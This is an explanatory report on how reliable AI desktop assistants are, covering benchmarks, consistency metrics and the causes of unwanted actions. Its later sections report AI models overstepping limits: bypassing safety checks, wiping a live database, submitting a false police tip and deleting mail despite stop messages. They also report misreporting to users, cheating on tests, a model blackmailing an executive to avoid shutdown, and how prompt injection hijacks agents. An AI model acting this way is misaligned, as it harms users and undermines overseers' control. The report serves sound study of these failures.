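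CoAct-1's results also show that a fixed test can reveal little about how well an assistant handles other people's requests. It scored 59.9 per cent on OSWorld-Verified with 100 steps, compared with Claude Sonnet 4's 41.4, but in the arena its correctness rate was ten points lower than Claude Sonnet 4's. Wang and colleagues found that assistants with extra tools often chose the wrong one or misused it on users' own tasks.

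The arena probably overstates how much users would value a good process in everyday use, because its participants watched the work, whereas someone who delegates a chore wants to do something else in the meantime. A visible recovery from a mistake may impress a viewer, but it matters less to someone who sees only the finished spreadsheet. Good questions are an exception, since users have to answer them whether or not they watch the work.

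### Work judged by an employer's standard

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work and graded the results as it would an employee's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November 2026 round met that standard. The tasks were professional, such as designing graphics, planning research and analysing data, so the results apply to personal chores only by analogy.

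Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Yet the two models at the top of the index both fell short of the standard for employees.

The October round explains part of the difference. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) notes that benchmarks favour work that is easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for particular benchmarks. In the October round, the models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on work that needed judgement. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 per cent of the requirements, but these may have been the easier ones. Epoch would have rejected each piece of their work, or sent it back for revision, if a person had submitted it.

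GPT-6 Astra made one mistake that a hurried reader would miss. It ran an experiment on other models with a text limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Checking the arithmetic would not have caught the error, because it came from the set-up.

However, Epoch dropped one task from the evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. By this standard, an assistant becomes useful one task at a time, and it could be useful for ordering a household's groceries long before it is useful for preparing its tax return.

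### Context, speed and cost

An assistant that passes tests can still be of little use on a machine that lacks the user's accounts and files. *On Computer Use* (navan.dev, 2026) reports that a new virtual machine without accounts or applications was "not much of a personal assistant". The developer behind the site gave his assistant all his credentials, and it now sets up software through his logged-in browser while he does other things. He accepts the risk that it may accidentally delete everything, but many people would not.

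Assistants can be much slower than people on short tasks. In tests by Koh and colleagues, an assistant built on a mid-sized open model took a median of 26.6 minutes on OSWorld tasks that take a person about two minutes. Having several copies work in parallel under a manager model cut this to 21.4 minutes. On longer tasks, assistants can be faster than people. GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task on the subset of OSWorld 2.0 it was tested on, while people take a median of 1.6 hours per task on the full set. A long wait matters little if the user can leave the assistant alone, but it matters a lot if they have to stay and approve steps.

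Cost per attempt can also understate the cost of finished work. Simular's Sai costs $15.70 per attempt on OSWorld 2.0 tasks and fully completes 28.25 per cent of them, so each fully completed task costs about $56. Partly finished work has some value, but someone has to check which parts are done.

### Time saved against time spent checking

Suppose a task takes a user *T* minutes by hand. With an assistant, the user spends *d* minutes writing the request and *c* minutes checking the result. The assistant succeeds with probability *p*, and repairing a failure takes *r* minutes. If the checks catch every mistake, then on average

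time saved = *T* − *d* − *c* − (1 − *p*) × *r*

The examples below use *p* = 0.6, close to the best MyPCBench score above. The times are invented.

| Task | By hand | Request | Check | Average repair | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice list, with a link from each row to its email | 60 min | 3 min | 15 min | 0.4 × 30 = 12 min | 30 min |
| Invoice list without links, so the user reopens every email | 60 min | 3 min | 45 min | 0.4 × 30 = 12 min | 0 min |
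| Sending Pam $100 | 2 min | 0.5 min | 0.5 min | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 min | 0.2 min |

The assistant is equally good in both invoice examples, so whether it helps depends on how long checking takes. If it reliably marked the rows it was unsure of, the check might fall from 15 minutes to 5. That would save as much time as raising its success rate from 60 to 93 per cent. If a failure means doing the whole task again, so that *r* = *T*, the assistant saves time only when its success rate *p* is greater than (*d* + *c*)/*T*. This threshold is 30 per cent for the first invoice list and 50 per cent for the payment, which is a short task and so leaves little time to save.

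Assuming that checks catch every mistake is optimistic. Someone who compares each row with its email would miss the plumber's bill, because it never got a row.

The user could also skip the check. For the first invoice list, that saves more time only if an unnoticed failure loses the user less than about 68 minutes on average. With a success rate of 95 per cent, the limit rises to five and a half hours. It therefore makes sense to check fewer tasks as assistants improve, but a payment to the wrong account or a deleted folder can easily lose the user more than five and a half hours.

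## How predictable assistants are, and whether capability helps

Users can't tell from an average success rate which tasks an assistant will fail. Suppose two assistants each attempt the same 100 tasks several times, and both average 80 per cent. Assistant A always succeeds on the same 80 tasks and always fails on the other 20, so its user soon learns which ones to do by hand. Assistant B has an 80 per cent chance of success on every attempt at every task. A task that worked on Monday may fail on Tuesday, so its user never learns which tasks to do by hand.

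Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference as outcome consistency. They run each task several times, note the share of runs that succeed, *p̂*, and average over all tasks:

outcome consistency = average of (2*p̂* − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the assistant always completes it or always fails it, and 0 if the assistant completes it half the time. Assistant A therefore scores 1, and B scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. B completes a task five times in a row only 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵), while A does so on 80 of the 100 tasks.

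With only five runs per task, B's measured score would average about 0.49 instead of the true 0.36, because luck raises the score more than it lowers it. On about a third of the tasks, all five runs happen to succeed, giving a score of 1, which is 0.64 too high. On about a fifth, only three runs succeed, giving a score of 0.04, which is 0.32 too low. If the true consistency is *C* and the *K* runs are independent, the measured score averages *C* + (1 − *C*)/*K*, which for B is 0.36 + 0.64/5 = 0.488. An assistant that succeeded or failed by coin toss would average 0.2, despite a true consistency of 0.

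An early version of the paper used a consistency formula that gave a task a score of zero unless all its runs agreed. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the researchers publish their results, explains the error and the correction. Consistency figures in press coverage from early 2026 are therefore too low.

### Twelve measures in four dimensions

Rabanser and colleagues took their four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers don't accept good average performance as proof that a system is reliable. They use "predictability" narrowly to mean whether an assistant's stated confidence indicates when it is likely to be wrong.

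| Dimension | Measure | How the score works (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2*p̂* − 1)² |
| | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between two runs in how often they use each type of action |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps that must change to turn one run into another |
| | Resources | *e*^(−*v*), where *v* is the average variation in cost, time and calls, relative to their means |
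| Robustness | Faults, changed formats and rewording (one score each) | Success rate under the change divided by the normal success rate, up to 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often a success gets higher confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)², with success as 1 and failure as 0 |
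| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the assistant breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity when it does break one |

Discrimination matters because a user can't decide which results to check from calibration alone. If B states 80 per cent confidence on every task, its calibration is perfect, but its discrimination is 0.5, the same as guessing, and the user has no reason to check one result before another. A could state 100 per cent on the tasks it can do and 0 per cent on the rest, and would score 1 on both calibration and discrimination. B can improve its discrimination only if it detects after a run that something went wrong.

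The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average would hide rare disasters. An assistant that behaves well on 99 per cent of tasks and causes the worst kind of harm on the rest would score 0.99 for safety. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses no combined score and recommends setting a minimum for each measure before the tests begin.

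### What 15 models scored

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an assistant to browse the web, read files or run code. In τ-bench, the assistant works for an airline, talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the study used the remaining 26.

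Each assistant attempted every task five times. Another model reworded each task five times, with the typos and abbreviations of ordinary users. The researchers also made some tool calls fail, renamed data fields, and changed date formats. After each task, they asked the assistant how confident it was, from 0 to 100. A second model judged whether the assistant had broken any rules.

The table compares three of the models on τ-bench, using Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

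| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Tasks with no rule broken | 36% | 95% | 94% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

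Claude 3 Haiku is a small model, so the first column isn't a fair starting point for measuring progress, but it does show how to read the scores. The model was fairly consistent because it mostly failed, and rewording didn't lower its success rate because it had few successes to lose. Its overall score of 0.70 looks respectable even though it failed four tasks in five and broke a rule in nearly two-thirds of them.

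Rabanser and colleagues found that across all 15 models, overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while success rates rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. According to Princeton, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

"Small" describes the gains on GAIA better than those on τ-bench. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the failure rate on τ-bench fell by about half, and the gap between the overall score and a perfect 1 shrank by about two-fifths. Most models also had little room to improve on robustness, which makes up a third of the overall score.

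**Consistency** improved least. With only 26 tasks, GPT-5.5's lead of 0.03 over GPT-5.2 in outcome consistency could come from a single task. The same model can also be much less consistent in one setting than another. Princeton's *Benchmark*, the results page for GAIA, gives 0.60 for the agent whose success rate matches GPT-5.5's, compared with 0.83 on τ-bench. After adjusting for having only five runs, 0.60 corresponds to a true consistency of about 0.50. The agent's resource score of 0.61 means that cost, time and calls varied by roughly half their average from run to run, which most people would find hard to budget for.

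Across runs, the assistants chose similar types of action but in different orders. This seems to conflict with *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, which found that the order of tools was fairly stable, but the difference is probably due to the tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 0.82 for consistency in the order of its actions on the airline tasks, which had a fixed set of tools, but 0.53 on GAIA, where it could search the whole web for an answer.

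**Robustness** was high for failed tool calls and changed formats but varied for rewording. On GAIA, scores for rewording ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. Even the agent with the best overall reliability scored 0.77, so it lost almost a quarter of its successes when the wording changed. However, not every rewording kept the question equally difficult. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, and one of its rewordings already names Paris.

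The high scores for failed tool calls mean less than they seem to. The test triggered a fault in 20 per cent of calls, but in the published pseudocode the software then retries up to three times. A lasting error would therefore reach the model in only about 2 per cent of calls, which is a mild test for an assistant whose user has a poor internet connection.

Calibration, which is one measure of predictability, improved, especially in Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. An assistant that gets about 70 per cent of questions right can be well calibrated by reporting 70 per cent confidence on every question, but those reports don't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

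Safety improved too, and each company's most capable models broke the fewest rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

These results come from one harness per set of tasks. When the researchers checked the GAIA harness, they found that agents could get the correct answers from an input file or from copies on the web, and they closed those routes before the final tests. The study includes no model released after May 2026, and neither set of tasks takes place on a personal desktop.

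### Repeated runs on a desktop

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) had agents repeat desktop tasks from OSWorld. Agent S3, running on GPT-5, solved about 78 per cent of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36 per cent in all ten. It therefore succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on about 42 per cent of the tasks.

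Agent S3 resembles assistant A more than assistant B. Its success rate in a single run was about 58 per cent. If that had been its chance on every task, it would have succeeded ten times in a row less than 1 per cent of the time. It can be trusted with a large group of tasks, but a user who has seen it complete a task once can't tell whether that task belongs to the group.

The researchers also ran six models three times on each task. Dividing the share of tasks a model solved in all three runs by its single-run success rate gives the chance that a model that solves a task once will solve it again in the next two runs.

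| Model | Success in one run | Success in all three runs | Chance that two more runs succeed after a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 79% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9% | 22.2% | 67% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 25.3% | 15.2% | 60% |
| OpenCUA | 22.6% | 12.5% | 55% |

The last column ranks the models in the same order as their success rates. Someone who tries a chore once, sees it work and then hands it over to the assistant is better off with the more capable model. Even with Claude Sonnet 4.6, about one such chore in eight would fail in the next two attempts.

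An average pass rate can completely hide changes in which tasks an assistant passes from one run to the next. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of how assistants handle individual parts of an interface, GPT-5 mini working from screenshots passed 52.5 per cent of 278 tasks in each of two runs. Yet 17.3 per cent of the tasks had a different result the second time, with as many going from pass to fail as from fail to pass.

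### Why the same request gives different results

A model writes its output one token at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects each choice. Even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the token with the highest score, the same request often produces different text from one run to the next.

Part of the explanation is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer kept three digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 and then adding 0.004 again would give 1.00, because each sum would round down. Adding the two small numbers first would give 0.008, and the total would round up to 1.01. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a difference in the last digit can change which token scores highest when the top two scores are nearly equal.

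*The Token Not Taken* (2026) takes up an explanation from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, for why the order of addition changes between runs, which rounding alone doesn't explain. A server processes requests from several users together, in a *batch*, and the size of the batch affects the order of the server's calculations. Running the same batch again would give the same result, but a user's request may be in a large batch at noon and a small one at midnight. Other people's use of the service can therefore change what an assistant does on someone's computer.

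One changed token can change everything an assistant does afterward. If the model searches for "bill" instead of "invoice", it gets different messages, and every later decision depends on what it reads there. Min and Chen's results suggest that summaries of a long task can also make two runs diverge.

Providers can also replace a model without changing its name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out. This changes the results for every user at once, and users can't prevent it by changing settings on their own machines. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that evidence of reliability applies only to the exact system tested. Changing the model, prompt or tools means repeating the affected tests.

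Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried to remove all randomness from the models' choices by setting the temperature to zero and using software that gives the same result whatever the batch size. A model run this way repeats its mistakes as well as its correct choices. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5 to 18.0 per cent for OpenCUA and from 15.2 to 20.5 per cent for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2 to 16.6 per cent for Qwen.

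Even then, OpenCUA solved 25.9 per cent of tasks in a single run and 18.0 per cent in all three. The two figures would have been equal if nothing had varied, so something on the computer probably still differed between runs, such as how quickly a window opened. In a separate test, the researchers made cosmetic changes to the screen that didn't affect the task. The share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs fell from 61.2 to 55.7 per cent. GPT-5's share fell by less, and Kimi's hardly changed.

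Unclear instructions mattered more. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to state exactly what counted as success, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 45.4 to 57.6 per cent for GPT-5 and from 61.2 to 67.3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They took the details from the script that checked the results, so the gains show how much ambiguity lowered the scores, not what an ordinary user could achieve by writing more carefully. But ordinary requests are often vaguer than test instructions, and an assistant that interprets "unpaid" differently on two days will produce different lists.

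Having several valid ways to reach a goal adds to the variation. Suppose an assistant knows two ways to find unpaid invoices. It can search the mailbox, which works, or read the bank's website, which fails because the login has expired. If it picks between them at random, it succeeds half the time and its outcome consistency is 0. An assistant that knows only one of these ways scores 1, because it either always succeeds or always fails. If the bank login worked, the assistant that knows both ways would also score 1, although its actions would still differ from run to run.

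### Whether capability and predictability trade off

There is some evidence that more capable assistants can be less predictable. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task, but they did not test that explanation directly.

The scores for individual agents don't show a general trade-off between accuracy and consistency. On the Princeton tracker, which averages GAIA and τ-bench, the four most accurate agents succeed on 75 to 80 per cent of tasks and score between 0.81 and 0.87 for outcome consistency. The least accurate, Claude 3 Haiku, succeeds on 16.7 per cent and scores 0.80. The ten agents between them in accuracy are less consistent, scoring from 0.55 to 0.73.

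Some of this pattern follows from the formula. If the average success rate is *a*, outcome consistency is at least (2*a* − 1)². This minimum is 0 when an assistant succeeds half the time, but 0.36 when it succeeds 80 per cent of the time and 0.44 when it succeeds 16.7 per cent of the time. A small model can therefore look consistent mainly because it fails often. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku has the same outcome consistency, 0.84, as three agents that succeed on 69 to 79 per cent of the questions.

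In the desktop results, the more capable models were also more likely to repeat a success, which suggests that capability doesn't come at the expense of predictability. Clearer instructions improved both. They raised GPT-5's success rate in a single run from 57.6 to 68.1 per cent, and its success across three runs rose by about as much.

Fixed workflows show that developers can still face a trade-off when designing a particular assistant. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried a looser version, in which a model writes a plan once and reuses it. This made little or no difference to two of the three models tested. Plans based on earlier runs worked better for GPT-5. With the clearer instructions already in place, its share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 57.6 to 65.1 per cent after two rounds of revision. Kimi gained less, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse. The researchers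 told the system which earlier runs had succeeded, which a user may not know.

In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest a similar approach in which assistants explore different strategies during development, then follow a single strategy when people use them. Like a fixed workflow, this suits repeated chores better than new requests, because new requests have no earlier runs to learn from.

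None of these scores measures how well users can predict an assistant's actions. Greater capability may make prediction harder, because a more capable assistant has more ways to achieve a goal, and the user might not think to forbid some of them.

### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues defend measuring reliability separately against the objection that a sufficiently capable assistant would be reliable anyway. They agree that an assistant that never failed would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully claim complete confidence. But they argue that current models are far from that point and that researchers keep writing harder tests, so two assistants with the same success rate can still fail in very different ways.

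For consistency, the objection has some force even when an assistant is not perfect. By the formula above, an assistant that succeeds 95 per cent of the time must score at least 0.81, and one that succeeds 99 per cent of the time must score at least 0.96. High accuracy doesn't guarantee a high score for discrimination or robustness to rewording. An assistant that is right 99 per cent of the time may still report as much confidence in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

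Rabanser and colleagues think that in high-stakes, unsupervised work, how an assistant fails stops mattering only once it succeeds 99.9 to 99.999 per cent of the time. On a personal computer, the threshold depends on the task. Someone who delegates 20 tasks a day would see a failure about every five days at a 99 per cent success rate and every 50 days at 99.9 per cent. A failure every 50 days may be acceptable when the assistant is drafting replies, but not when it means losing a folder.

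They also admit that reliability could be improving quickly, even though it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If the current trend continued in a straight line, reliability would be perfect in about three years. They don't expect that to happen, because they think going from 90 to 99 per cent is about as hard as going from 99 to 99.9. The study doesn't test that assumption, and its newest models are too old to show which forecast is closer.

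The second objection is that people don't always want consistency. A tool for brainstorming should produce different ideas each time, and an assistant that varies its approach may get past an obstacle that would stop one that doesn't. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users of their measures can give consistency less weight or leave out parts of it.

The objection applies to the measures of actions but barely to outcome consistency, which compares only success and failure. Ten runs that produced ten different but good party invitations would score 1. Someone who wants a new invitation each time still wants the assistant to save the draft every time, and not to send it to the guests in one run out of ten.

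## Why assistants take actions the user did not want

An assistant might email a party invitation when the user asked only for a draft. This can happen for several reasons, and no single remedy works for all of them. Anthropic's March 2026 engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four causes of dangerous actions by a coding assistant, each of which could also produce the unwanted email.

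| Cause | How it could lead to the unwanted email |
|---|---|
| Overreach | The assistant knows the user wanted a draft, but the party is on Saturday and sending the invitation now would help |
| Honest mistake | It takes the guest list for a set of test addresses that nobody reads |
| Prompt injection | An earlier message from a guest contains text that the model wrongly treats as an instruction to send |
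| A goal of the model's own | The model sends the email to further an aim that the user never gave it |

To tell these causes apart, someone has to know what the user had authorised and what the assistant had read.

### Overreach

Anthropic's engineers call overreach "overeager" behaviour and keep an internal log of it. In one case, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on a project. Programmers often have some branches on their own machine and others on a server they share with colleagues. The assistant listed the branches on the server, selected those whose names matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the ones on their own machine.

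Other cases in the log began with an obstacle. After a login error, the assistant searched the machine's settings for other access keys, which might have been meant for different work. When a safety check stopped it from releasing software, it tried again with the check turned off. Both actions would look like sensible problem-solving to someone who knew only the goal.

Assistants can take actions the user did not want because requests usually name a result without saying how to reach it. Training can make this more likely. If developers reward a model for completed tasks and check only the final state, a model that meets a login error, finds a spare key and finishes the task will get more reward than one that stops and reports the error.

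In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at *The Washington Post*, asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs that he could have delivered. Operator ordered a dozen through the grocery service Instacart and charged $31.43, including fees and a tip, to his saved card. OpenAI acknowledged that Operator's usual request for approval had failed. Operator relied on its model to judge when it needed approval, so a misjudgement was enough to let the order through. A year later, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.6 had sent emails without permission, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*.

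On 9 October 2026 the company published a longer list in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and staff use, Claude models had done four kinds of thing on real systems:

- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website;
- worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee;
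- used link-shortening services to get past limits in the tool that fetches web pages.

Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It judged the real-world impact minimal but turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

Most of the cases were what Anthropic calls "persistence", which means working around a restriction when the task can't be finished as given. A Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), says the cases described in detail arose in ordinary work such as web searches and data collection. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets and permitted actions might have prevented some of them, but concedes that people give models ambiguous tasks every day.

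AISI, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, found the same persistence in cybersecurity tests in July 2026. It counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the scope of the task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. All five models cheated in some runs. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives rates from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4. A second model counted the cases and may have missed some, so AISI treats the rates as lower bounds.

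In one of these runs, a set-up error had made the task impossible. The model kept trying to complete it and eventually ran code that contacted internet services outside AISI's systems, which set off a security alert. Many human testers would have reported that the task was broken.

Overreach is also the most common complaint among users who post about misbehaving assistants. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 such reports from public websites. A model labelled 43.4 per cent of them as overeagerness and 17.2 per cent as destructive actions (a report can have several labels). It rated 78.8 per cent as negligible or minor and 3.4 per cent as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and the sites include GitHub and Hacker News, where programmers gather. The reports give an idea of what goes wrong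 but not how often, because people rarely post about sessions that go well.

### How often assistants cheat on ordinary tasks

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One controlled test measures the share of runs in which an assistant cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios, for each of 20 models.

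*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes tests in which an assistant counted as cheating if it tampered with the software that scored it, reached the goal in a way that undermined the goal, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. The scenarios covered 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one scenario, the assistant was asked to free up space in a file store that several programming teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

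| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates are rough. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so the order of models with similar scores is unreliable. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

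Gemini 3.8 Flash would probably cheat on less than 62.8 per cent of household chores, because a scenario can only measure cheating if it contains a shortcut, and many chores don't. The 62.8 per cent average also counts fooling a scorer the same as deleting another team's file, although only the second destroys something. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private tests to AI developers.

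### Honest mistakes about what an action affects

An assistant can also do damage while trying to do only what the user asked, because it misjudges what its action will affect. In one case from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a cluster (a group of computers that many people share). The assistant looked up the running jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although that job could have belonged to a colleague.

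A command often doesn't show what its effects will be. Deleting a file from a synchronised folder can also remove it from the user's phone, and deleting a calendar entry can send a cancellation to every guest. An address called "team" may reach three people or three hundred. The assistant would have to look up these facts before acting, and it has no reason to look unless something suggests a problem.

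In July 2025, Replit's coding assistant caused the best-known loss of this kind. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with it and had told it to make no changes without his approval. The assistant ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company separated development databases from live ones.

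Because Lemkin had banned changes, the assistant's change to the database was overreach as well as a mistake. A model that followed instructions more reliably would have left the database alone. But a separate copy for development would have limited the damage to test data, even if the model had still ignored the ban.

Sometimes people give the model the wrong facts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. A user could make a similar error by describing a mailbox as a test account when the assistant is logged in to the real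 one.

The false police tip in Anthropic's October report also came from a test that ran on the real web. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), on 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then performing them. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

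Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) lists what the instructions prohibited: logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive. They didn't prohibit submitting forms in general, so the model had to identify a made-up witness statement as potentially harmful without a specific rule. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

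An assistant can also lose track of its instructions. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, told her OpenClaw assistant to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to take no action until she told it to. According to Goldman (2026), this had worked for weeks in a test inbox, but in her real inbox the assistant began deleting mail, and Yue had to run to her Mac mini to stop it. In a post that Willison quotes, Yue wrote that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and her instruction was lost in the process. The test inbox was too small to reveal this problem because the assistant's record never grew long enough to need a summary.

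It is unclear how many emails Yue lost. Goldman writes that the assistant deleted the entire inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. The explanation of the cause is Yue's own, but the experiment by Wang, Zhang and colleagues makes it plausible because their assistant also began deleting emails after compaction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find.

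The assistant carried on after the user sent it three messages telling it to stop, at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m. Compaction doesn't explain this. The harness may have held new messages until the model finished its current run, or the model may have received the messages and continued anyway.

### Prompt injection

A model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the text of every email or page the assistant has opened as a single sequence of tokens. The harness adds markers to show where each part came from, and developers train the model to obey the user and treat everything else as information. This training makes the model less likely to obey instructions in an email or page, but doesn't rule it out. Suitably worded text can still work as a command because the model reads emails and commands with the same mechanism.

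Suppose someone sends the user an email that looks like a bill but also contains instructions addressed to the assistant. The user asks for a spreadsheet of unpaid invoices, the assistant's search finds the email, and the model reads it. If the model treats those instructions as part of its task, its next tool call may forward other messages to the attacker. The mail program accepts the call because the assistant has the user's permissions. The user may still get a correct spreadsheet and not notice that the messages were forwarded.

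Database programmers had a similar problem when websites pasted whatever a visitor typed into a database command, because a visitor could type something that changed the command. The usual solution is to send the command and the visitor's text separately, which guarantees that the database never runs the text. This works because database commands have a strict grammar that marks where data belongs. Requests in ordinary language have no such grammar, and a model that handles email has to read it to do its job.

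The model cannot ignore every instruction it finds in its data. A user who says "do what Pam asks in her last message" wants the assistant to follow instructions in an email. Recipes, forms and directions to a hotel are instructions too. The model has to decide whether the user would want it to follow a given text, and an attacker can word malicious instructions to look like ones the user would want followed.

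Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, reported on 1 September that a researcher had put up a web page and asked Claude Code to summarise it, a seemingly safe task. Claude Code ran the attacker's code in up to 80 per cent of attempts. Anthropic replied that the product was working as designed.

That 80 per cent is the highest rate the researcher achieved, but it may be a better measure of the danger than an average. The rate of accidents depends on the user's tasks, whereas an attacker can try many texts in private and publish the one that works best, which can then reach everybody who uses the same assistant. Some designs therefore fix the plan before the model reads anything untrusted, and others check each action before it runs.

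### A goal of the model's own

The fourth cause is that the model pursues an aim of its own against the user's instructions. Anthropic's examples of such aims are protecting another model, shaping an evaluation and steering a human colleague. With the other three causes, the model is still trying to do the task as it understands it.

Training could produce unwanted actions because it can reward only behaviour, not the motive behind it. A model that aims to help users and one that helps because helping earns reward may act alike until helping and earning reward require different actions. Faisal reports evidence from a study Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment.

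The clearest examples come from invented scenarios. In one that Anthropic published in 2025, a model controlled a fictional company's email account. It read messages showing that an executive was having an affair and was going to shut the model down that afternoon. In some runs, it threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The researchers designed the scenario to give the model few other ways to avoid being replaced, so the test shows that a model can behave this way but doesn't measure how often one would on a personal computer. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing the behaviour in those tests.

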